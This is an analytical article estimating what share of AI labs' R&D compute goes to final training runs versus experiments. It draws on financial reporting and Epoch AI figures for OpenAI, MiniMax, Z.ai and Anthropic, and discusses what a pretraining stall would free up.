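A trial run sometimes produces a model good enough to release. R1-Zero began as a test of whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. DeepSeek then trained R1 separately from the same base model and released both. R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000, for the total of 147,000 reported earlier. If DeepSeek had not released R1-Zero, more than two thirds of those hours would count as experiment compute.

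GPT-4.5 is a much larger case. On the day of its release, Chen told Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that the model proved OpenAI could continue the scaling paradigm, and described it as the point "at that next order of magnitude". In that sense, the run was a test of the scaling law as well as a product. If OpenAI had shelved the model, the company's final-run share for 2024 would have dropped from about a tenth to perhaps 2%.

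When an AI research agent launches a training run to test an idea, that run is an ordinary experiment. But the agent also uses compute to read, plan and write code, which people used to do without adding to the compute bill. According to Air Street Press, by 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. All of this internal use counts as experiment compute, even when an agent fixes a bug in the final run, because only the training itself counts toward that run.

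As agents take over more of the work, the final-run share can therefore fall without any increase in experimentation. Suppose a lab spends $10 million of its $100 million R&D compute budget on final runs, a share of 10%. If it then adds $25 million of compute for agents to do work that its staff used to do, the share drops to 8%, even though the lab trains the same models.

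## How OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was divided

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $480 million on the final training runs of the models it released, or 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on R&D compute in 2024. The $5 billion figure is derived from financial documents that reporters had seen.

### The $5 billion

In September 2024, OpenAI was raising money and sent financial documents to potential investors. Isaac and Griffith (2024) described the documents in the New York Times article *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money*, reporting that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of roughly $5 billion that year. On 9 October, Weinberg (2024) reported more of the projections in The Information article *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. Epoch AI took three figures for compute from the two outlets' reporting.

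| | Reported for 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate of 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Research | $1 billion, amortised over "multiple years" | $2 billion |
| R&D compute | | $5 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| All compute | | $6.8 billion |

A company amortises a cost by recording it in instalments over several years. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI used two years, so it doubled the $1 billion recorded for 2024 to estimate that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year. This estimate ignores instalments left over from 2023. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on research compute in 2023, $250 million of that would be recorded in 2024, and the new spending in 2024 would be $1.5 billion.

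Epoch AI combined training and research because it doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. OpenAI evidently budgets for them separately, since it projected $10 billion for training in 2026 and another $5 billion for research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. "Training" may mean large runs and "research" smaller tests, but the reporting doesn't confirm this.

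OpenAI also had an incentive to label ambiguous expenses as training rather than inference. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* describes a measure of profit, shown to investors, that left out the cost of training. If OpenAI labeled some of the cost of serving customers as training, the $5 billion figure is too high, though no one has shown that it did.

OpenAI used only $340 million in cash in the first half of 2024, which seems low compared with its compute spending. This is probably because Microsoft, its main investor and cloud provider, supplied part of its investment as computing credits. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a report that credits covered much of the cost of training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash.

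### The $480 million

A lab pays for a model's training months before it releases the model, so Epoch AI matched spending in 2024 with models released from April 2024 through March 2025. The three-month delay is a rule of thumb, but it suits the model that matters most, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained in mid-2024 and released in February 2025. Counting only models released in 2024 would have left it out.

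The window matches 2024 spending less well at its edges. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and may have paid for some of its training in 2023. Any model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 but released after March 2025 counts as experiment compute in this estimate, which makes the final-run share too low.

AIgazine's *OpenAI spent $7B on compute in 2024* gives Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 as $400 million, close to the $390 million midpoint calculated earlier. That leaves about $80 million for all the other releases. For these, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations as a 10th-to-90th percentile range and converted it into dollars. The conversion below assumes 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. The last two rows use the midpoints for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as the base.

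| Models | Epoch AI's range | Low cost | Geometric midpoint | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $19 million | $42 million | $94 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | $2 million | $6 million | $19 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | $2 million | $19 million | $187 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of the base models' compute | $0.5 million | $3 million | $14 million |
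| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | $0.4 million | $4 million | $42 million |

The midpoints add up to a little over $70 million, close to the $80 million figure. The estimate for Sora Turbo, a video generator, is the most uncertain, with a high end 100 times its low end. If the high estimate is right, the share spent on final training runs would rise from 9.6% to about 13%.

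The o-series reasoning models are o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the version of o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it added only the later training. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, for which 30% utilisation is probably too high. At 10%, the high estimate would be $43 million, still under 1% of R&D compute.

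### How much the share depends on the assumptions

OpenAI's spending on research compute could plausibly have been $1 billion, if it spent no more than it recorded, or $3 billion, if it spread the cost over three years. The final training runs could also have cost much more than Epoch AI estimates.

| R&D compute | Share if final runs cost $480 million | Share if final runs cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
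| $4 billion (research $1 billion) | 12% | 25% |
| $5 billion (research $2 billion) | 9.6% | 20% |
| $6 billion (research $3 billion) | 8% | 17% |

The amortisation schedule looks like the least certain assumption, but changing it shifts the final runs' share of R&D compute by only a few percentage points. The estimated cost of the final runs matters more, and GPT-4.5 accounts for five sixths of it. For that cost to reach $1 billion, GPT-4.5 would have to cost $750 million, the 90th percentile worked out earlier, and the other models three times their estimates. Final runs would have to cost $2.5 billion to make up half of R&D compute, far more than any combination of Epoch AI's ranges gives. It is therefore much safer to say that final runs were a minority of R&D compute than that they were a tenth.

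The two amounts also use different prices, since the $5 billion reflects what OpenAI paid and the cost of the final runs relies on an assumed rental price. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a summary of The Information's July 2024 reporting, lists OpenAI's price as $10.30 an hour for a server with eight chips, about a quarter below Microsoft's lowest public price. If OpenAI rented its H100s at $1.50 an hour, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 cost about $280 million and the final runs' share was about 7%.

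The investor documents are also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI wrote them before the year ended and their last-quarter figures are projections. Spending was growing so fast that this quarter made up a large share of the total. Epoch AI's database rates figures from credible but secondary sources, such as news reports based on insiders, as "likely" rather than "confident" (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). The figure for experiment spending has the weakest support, because nobody reported it and any error in the figures for R&D compute or the final runs carries over into it.

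### Conflicting reports on inference

Two other sources put OpenAI's 2024 inference spending at about twice the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI used. In July 2024 The Information estimated $4 billion, relying on a person who knew the servers that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the cluster was equivalent to 350,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. At $10.30 an hour for eight chips, renting 350,000 for a year costs $3.9 billion, so the estimate seems to be a full year's rent on the cluster at its size that summer.

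The journalist Ed Zitron later obtained documents on OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. His article *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reports that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024, with quarterly spending rising from $547 million in the first quarter to $1.47 billion in the fourth. Spending in the third quarter was $1.005 billion, or about $4 billion a year, which is close to The Information's estimate from that July.

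The smaller figure, $1.8 billion, may cover only paying customers. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for its paying users. The margin was 52% at the end of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Compute Margin' Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. At that margin, serving paying users would cost 48% of OpenAI's $3.7 billion in revenue, or about $1.8 billion. The match is partly luck, since the margin was only about 35% in January 2024 and the average cost over the year must have been more than 48% of revenue. Still, it suggests that the $1.8 billion leaves out the cost of serving most of the people who used ChatGPT for free.

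If the original $6.8 billion excluded the cost of serving free users, OpenAI's total compute bill was closer to $8.8 billion, and R&D compute could still have been $5 billion. Hardware evidence makes this higher total less plausible. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that $6.8 billion corresponds to 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed implies 384,000. The margins of error overlap, but a larger bill would widen the gap between the two estimates.

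The total may instead have been right and the division wrong. If inference accounted for $3.77 billion of the $6.8 billion, about $3 billion remains for R&D compute, and the final-run share rises to 16%. Some of what Azure billed as inference may have been OpenAI's own use of its models, for example to generate synthetic data. That would count as R&D compute and lower the share again.

### The audited accounts

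In June 2026 Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026). Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives these figures for 2024:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion |
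| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion |

OpenAI's revenue matched the forecast it had given investors, but its costs were higher. The forecast of a $5 billion loss on $3.7 billion of revenue implies costs of $8.7 billion, almost $4 billion less than the audited total. Part of the gap is stock compensation, which the forecast left out. Siegler, in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, quotes The Information describing stock compensation as one of OpenAI's biggest expenses.

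TechSpot treats R&D spending as mostly training and cost of revenue as mostly inference. This is a reasonable first approximation, but R&D spending also includes researchers' pay. The investor documents projected $700 million for salaries across the company and $500 million for data. If OpenAI recorded all of that under R&D, $6.6 billion remains for R&D compute, pay in shares and everything else. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for R&D compute fits easily within that amount, but so would $4 billion.

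OpenAI's accounts show a total R&D expense of $7.81 billion. R&D compute can't have exceeded that, so if the final runs cost $480 million, they made up at least 6% of R&D compute. A long amortisation schedule is also hard to defend. Over four years, research compute would be $4 billion and R&D compute $7 billion, which leaves only $0.8 billion for data and researchers' pay, including shares.

Siegler suspected that OpenAI's projections also spread the cost of training over several years. But if the $3 billion for training were also half of the actual cost, R&D compute would total $8 billion, more than the entire R&D expense. A three-year schedule for research alone is still possible, but a schedule of two years or less fits better.

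OpenAI's cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which lies between the two competing figures for inference spending and does not establish which is correct. It may also include payments unrelated to chips. Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, worth $494 million in 2024 according to Zitron's earlier documents. If OpenAI recorded that payment as a cost of revenue, inference accounted for at most $2.16 billion of the total.

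The Azure figure can be right only if OpenAI recorded more than $1.1 billion of inference elsewhere, either as R&D or as marketing, which might include the cost of free users. OpenAI's 2025 accounts make this more plausible, because Microsoft's charges under cost of revenue and marketing were $6.6 billion for the whole year, while the Azure documents show $8.67 billion of inference in the first nine months.

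Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out that Zitron used the Azure documents to accuse OpenAI of inflating its revenue, and that the audited accounts then proved him wrong. But he had calculated the revenue from Microsoft's share of it, while he read the inference costs directly from the documents. His mistake about revenue is therefore weak evidence against the inference cost figures.

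None of this tests the $480 million, because the published figures from the accounts do not show the cost of any single training run.

### Experiments and basic research

Subtracting the final runs leaves about $4.5 billion of R&D compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that most of OpenAI's fleet ran experiments rather than inference or training runs. This summary slightly overstates the finding, because the remainder includes complete training runs for models that OpenAI had not released by March 2025.

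If OpenAI's spending labels mean roughly what they appear to mean, more than half of its experiment compute in 2024 was training of some kind. The company put $3 billion under training, and the final runs of released models account for only about 16% of that. The other $2.5 billion presumably went to derisking runs, shelved models and early work on the releases of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on compute labeled research, which is the other 44% of experiment compute.

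Even the spending counted as research is not necessarily for basic research, meaning work on new ideas with no particular product in mind. A lab that tests ten ways of filtering the data for its next model is running experiments, but it already knows what it wants to build. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was probably smaller. Many of those experiments served a product that OpenAI planned to sell within months.

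The argument about a pretraining stall depends more on how much OpenAI was already spending on the search for new methods than on its total spending on experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows that amount. Going by the company's labels, it was probably no more than $2 billion in 2024, and it could have been a small fraction of that.

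## The division at other developers and in later years

OpenAI's 2024 result may be specific to that company and the year it trained GPT-4.5. Data from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), offer a check. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported their spending on R&D compute in their listing documents. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending.

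### MiniMax and Z.ai

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final training runs, implied by the share | $32 million | $27 million |
| Final-run share | 22.6% | 12.3% |

As in the estimate for OpenAI, the release window runs three months behind the spending window.

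Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range of answers. Each time, they drew a utilisation and a price per chip-hour, then used the costing formula to convert every model's operations into dollars. Where a developer had published too little about a model, they also drew its number of operations from a range.

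For pretraining, the simulation sets the 10th and 90th percentiles at 15% and 35% for utilisation and at $1.50 and $3 for price. At the geometric midpoints, 23% and $2.12, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $2.6 million. If the two inputs vary independently, the 90% interval for that run is about $1.3 million to $5.3 million.

Adding up several models does little to narrow this interval, because each draw uses the same utilisation and price for all of them. Denain and Wu treat both as market conditions at the time, which one company's models would share. If they had drawn separate values for each model, an overestimate for one would often have offset an underestimate for another.

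Reinforcement learning adds further uncertainty because the article's main text and appendix give different utilisation ranges for it. Denain and Wu probably used the appendix's lower range, since the appendix describes the simulation in detail. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of Z.ai's final-run cost under the lower range, switching to the higher one would reduce Z.ai's share from 12.3% to about 10.6%. The choice probably matters less for MiniMax, because the published cost of reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, $0.53 million, is under 2% of the company's estimated total for final runs.

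MiniMax's result depends much more on a single video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that it cost $18 million to train (90% interval $5 million to $51 million). They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), almost the same as Z.ai's.

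The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the R&D total includes experiments for its Hailuo video models. If video took a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, final training runs would make up about 18% of the rest. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, their share across all of MiniMax's models would be close to half.

In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the quarter before. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the earlier quarter. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the earlier quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final-run share 17%.

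For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. That leaves $33 million of its $216 million total for the second half of 2024, so spending would have had to rise more than fivefold between the two periods. The total also covers only what Z.ai paid outside providers for compute, not the hardware it owns. If either total for R&D compute is too low, the true final-run share is lower than the reported one.

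### From spending to operations

All these are shares of spending, and final runs usually get more operations out of each dollar than experiments do. If final runs take a share s of spending and get k times as many operations per dollar, then:

share of operations = k × s ÷ (k × s + 1 − s)

If final runs get twice as many operations per dollar as experiments (k = 2), they account for 17.5% of operations at OpenAI (9.6% of spending), 22% at Z.ai (12.3%) and 37% at MiniMax (22.6%). They would account for half of all operations if k were 9.4 at OpenAI, 7.1 at Z.ai or 3.4 at MiniMax. The MiniMax value is conceivable, since it would mean 40% utilisation in final runs and 12% in experiments. Final runs may therefore have accounted for most of MiniMax's operations with only 22.6% of the spending.

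Spending is the better measure for the argument about a stall, because a lab that cancels a final run frees chip-hours that its researchers then use at whatever utilisation their experiments achieve.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

OpenAI works at the frontier, where nobody yet knows which research directions will succeed at scale. Denain and Wu reason that a company further behind can learn from the leaders what works, skip many of the experiments and spend more of its budget on training. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of the budget at followers than at leaders.

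Followers can learn from papers, rumours and newly hired researchers, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A follower can also train on answers generated by a stronger model, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way.

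MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Z.ai may have used distillation too. The research company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, though Denain and Wu give this little weight, since the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. If both companies used distillation, it doesn't by itself explain why MiniMax's share is nearly twice as high.

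Three companies are too few to test the prediction. If the final-run share had nothing to do with distance from the frontier, OpenAI would still have the lowest of the three a third of the time. The uncertainty in each estimate is also about as large as the differences between the estimates. Under the alternative assumptions considered earlier, OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 7% to 25%, which includes the other two companies' shares. MiniMax, unlike Z.ai, has a large video business, and the OpenAI estimate is for an earlier year.

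The prediction is uncertain because learning from a leader can also make the final run cheaper. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, using a process that included distillation. If a follower halves its spending on both experiments and final runs, the share spent on final runs stays the same.

In dollar terms, followers spend less on experiments than the leaders do. Excluding final training runs, Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million, compared with $4.5 billion at OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because they had much less money. Epoch AI concludes from the two companies' budgets that followers still need to run experiments even though knowledge spreads from the leaders. A follower that hears about a new method still has to find out how to make it work, and then needs perhaps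 three months to train a model with it.

### Developers that publish their development costs

Some developers of open models report their own development costs, so outsiders don't have to estimate them from financial documents. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives chip-hours for SmolLM3, the three-billion-parameter model whose training Hugging Face had to restart.

| SmolLM3 | H100-hours |
|---|---|
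| Main training run | 276,480 |
| Pretraining ablations | 69,120 |
| Ablations for a later stage of training | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

The main run took 63% of the total. Without the restart and debugging, it would have taken 71%.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025) reports that developing a series of OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs, so the final runs accounted for about two thirds of the total. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni et al., 2022) covers a 176-billion-parameter model that BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained in 2022. It attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final model. The rest came from other work, including smaller models. BigScience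 released some of those, so counting all the released models would give a higher share.

| Developer or model | What the total covers | Measured in | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Whole company | Dollars | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Whole company | Dollars | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Whole company | Dollars | 22.6% |
| MiniMax without Hailuo's final runs | Whole company | Dollars | 12.2% |
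| DeepSeek-V3 | One model | Compute, partly guessed | 20–33% |
| BLOOM | One project | Carbon emissions | 37% |
| SmolLM3 | One model | Chip-hours | 63% |
| OLMo | A series of models | Environmental impact | About 67% |

Final runs made up most of the total for SmolLM3 and OLMo. Much of the contrast with the companies probably comes from what the totals cover. Hugging Face counted the work that led to one model, while OpenAI's annual total also includes research for models years away and projects that never led to a release. The units also matter, because chips that are idle between experiments cost as much to rent as busy ones but use less power. Experiments therefore look smaller when measured in energy or emissions than in dollars.

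The catch-up effect may also be strongest in the open projects, because their teams could start from published architectures and training recipes instead of having to discover new ones. That would explain a high final-run share, but the totals cover different things, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap the effect accounts for.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's R&D expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. These figures include researchers' pay as well as compute. Epoch AI uses a reported total of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's cloud compute in 2025. If that was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, R&D compute came to about $8 billion. That would be $3 billion more than in 2024, but its share of the total would have fallen from about three quarters to about half.

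The R&D portion appears larger in the accounts. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of its payments to Microsoft under R&D and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, a ratio of 64 to 36. Microsoft's charges totaled $17.2 billion, more than the reported compute bill for all suppliers combined, so they may cover more than compute, such as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

The Azure documents discussed earlier point in the opposite direction, since the inference spending they show for the first nine months of 2025 is already half of everything Microsoft charged for the year. An even split is a reasonable middle estimate, but the records disagree too much for it to be precise.

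To keep the final-run share at 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend $0.8 billion to $1 billion on final runs, depending on which figure for R&D compute is right. That is at least twice the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. Since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the share may well have fallen in 2025. But frequent updates and heavier reinforcement learning could have made up the difference, and neither the accounts nor the reported compute figures show the cost of individual runs.

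### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's reported compute spending grew from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI divides the 2025 amount into $4.1 billion for R&D (60%) and $2.7 billion for inference. It calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's finances. For example, it calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all paid for inference.

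Better figures became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Most of it went to R&D, and Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers took less than $3 billion, which leaves about $6 billion or more, mostly for R&D.

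R&D kept its large share at Anthropic even though the company's revenue had grown to $16.3 billion, 14 times as high as a year earlier. This was possible because the cost of serving customers had fallen sharply relative to revenue. By Epoch AI's figures, inference cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, R&D's share shrank as the business grew, so customer growth doesn't shift every lab's compute in the same direction.

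Anthropic's accounts also show why R&D expense is a poor substitute for R&D compute. Its R&D expense in the same six months was $9.74 billion, according to R&D World, which is more than its entire compute bill. If R&D compute was around $6 billion, more than a third of the expense went to other things, such as pay. OpenAI's R&D expense of $19.18 billion for 2025 may likewise include large non-compute costs.

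Spending has since grown quickly. The figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and imply about $3.3 billion in the first. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts them at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year, and the company has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026.

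Such growth makes any future estimate of the final-run share sensitive to dates. A budget that quadruples in a year grows by about 41% in three months. If an analyst compares a set of final runs with spending from one quarter too late, the estimated share will be almost 30% too low, for example 10% when the true share is 14%.

Anthropic has also begun to describe how it divides its R&D compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track compute allocation, the amount of research that AI does, and the oversight of AI agents. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, the company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

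Neither percentage shows how much went to final runs. A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating that share, because a lab that trains one flagship model for three months of the year would devote a large share to final runs in some weeks and almost none in others.

These figures for OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 show how much compute went to R&D, but not how much of that went to the final training runs of released models.

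### Does most R&D compute go to experiments?

The argument about a pretraining stall assumes that most R&D compute already goes to experiments. This is probably true of the three companies with estimates of annual spending. For final runs to make up half of R&D compute, they would have to cost 5.2 times the estimate at OpenAI, 4.1 times at Z.ai and 2.2 times at MiniMax. Errors in price and utilisation seldom exceed a factor of two, so only at MiniMax could they bring final runs close to half, largely because the cost of one video model is uncertain.

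The premise that final training runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending is an extrapolation for later years, though a plausible one. If Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, final runs would have had to cost $3 billion to make up half of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Training runs have grown since then, but R&D compute budgets have grown too.

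The estimates above also leave out three of the largest developers, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, these three together had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimates, slightly more than half the combined capacity of the five frontier labs it tracks. Their parent companies own large fleets of chips and also use them for other businesses, so even the labs' total R&D compute is hard to establish.

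The premise holds only with the broad definition of experiments used so far. The available figures don't support the much stronger claim that most R&D compute goes to looking for new methods. At OpenAI in 2024, more than half of what remained after final runs was probably training of some kind. MiniMax's and Z.ai's totals for R&D compute aren't broken down this way, so the money left after their final runs could have paid for a broad search or for repeated attempts at the same kind of model.

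## What labs would do with compute freed by a pretraining stall

The argument's second premise is that labs would respond to a pretraining stall by moving compute into parallel experiments. This depends on how much compute a stall would free and what else the labs could do with it.

### How much a stall would free

Suppose a lab's R&D compute is R and its final-run share is f. Its experiments then get (1 − f) × R. If the lab stops all final training runs and gives their compute to experiments, the experiments get the whole of R, so they grow by

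R ÷ ((1 − f) × R) − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f)

The last column below shows how long a fleet that quadruples every year takes to grow by the same percentage.

| | Final-run share | Increase in experiment compute | Time to grow as much at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 27 days |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 14.0% | 35 days |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 29.2% | 67 days |
| OpenAI, highest share considered earlier | 25% | 33.3% | 76 days |

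OpenAI's compute has recently grown roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, ending every final training run would have given OpenAI's experiments about as much extra compute as a month of growth.

The comparison with growth in total capacity is a little unfair, because much of the new capacity went to customers. But a 10.6% increase is small even compared with growth in R&D compute alone. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and at that rate it grows 10.6% in two months.

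It is also an upper limit on the compute that a stall could free from final runs, because labs would still train and release models, only without making the pretraining runs larger. The next table applies OpenAI's 2024 share to the projected budget for 2025.

| | Final runs | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.48 billion | $4.52 billion |
| 2025, if final runs keep their share | $0.86 billion | $8.14 billion |
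| 2025, if final runs cost the same as in 2024 | $0.48 billion | $8.52 billion |
| 2025, if final runs end | $0 | $9.00 billion |

Even without a stall, the larger budget adds $3.6 billion to spending on experiments. A stall would add another $0.4 billion if final runs stayed at their old cost, or another $0.9 billion if labs stopped doing them.

### New capacity and redirected experiments

New chips are by far the largest source of extra experiments, but labs would get them with or without a stall. If final runs would otherwise have kept a constant share f of the growing compute budget, ending them raises experiment compute at every date by a fraction f ÷ (1 − f) over what it would have been without the stall, however fast the fleet grows.

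Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month in late 2025, and that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A lab with access to that much capacity could try several new methods at the frontier scale of 2023.

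Labs can't keep increasing their compute at this rate indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Both have been growing faster than the total, which tripled that year. If the two labs start at 20% and keep growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. A pretraining stall would then matter more, because if growth slowed to 50% a year, a 10.6% increase in compute would equal three months of growth.

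The remaining source of freed compute is preparation for larger pretraining runs, such as derisking runs, which a lab would no longer need. This work already counts as experiment compute, so dropping it would not raise total experiment compute but would leave more of it for other questions.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute goes to preparing for larger pretraining runs. OpenAI spent roughly $2.5 billion in 2024 on training that did not lead to a release in the period Epoch AI studied. If $1 billion of that was such preparation, a stall would free twice as much compute from preparation as from the final runs. OpenAI would have to use some of it to prepare whatever it scaled up instead.

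### The pause of 2024 and 2025

Events in 2024 and 2025 partly tested the premise of a pretraining stall. In late 2024, press reports said that companies were getting disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs, and headlines declared scaling dead. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that August, was the first main GPT version to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

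A shortage of chips explains part of this. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. Even that looks optimistic, because at 30% utilisation and the 16-bit speed used earlier, 250,000 H100s would need five months. OpenAI could not have spared that many GPUs without cutting deeply into its service to customers and its other research.

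The other part of the explanation is that post-training offered a better return. Epoch AI roughly estimates that tripling it cost another $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

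OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments than the company had time or compute for, and training data it didn't have. OpenAI was therefore short of compute for experiments even though it devoted about nine tenths of its R&D compute to them, which suggests that researchers would readily have used more.

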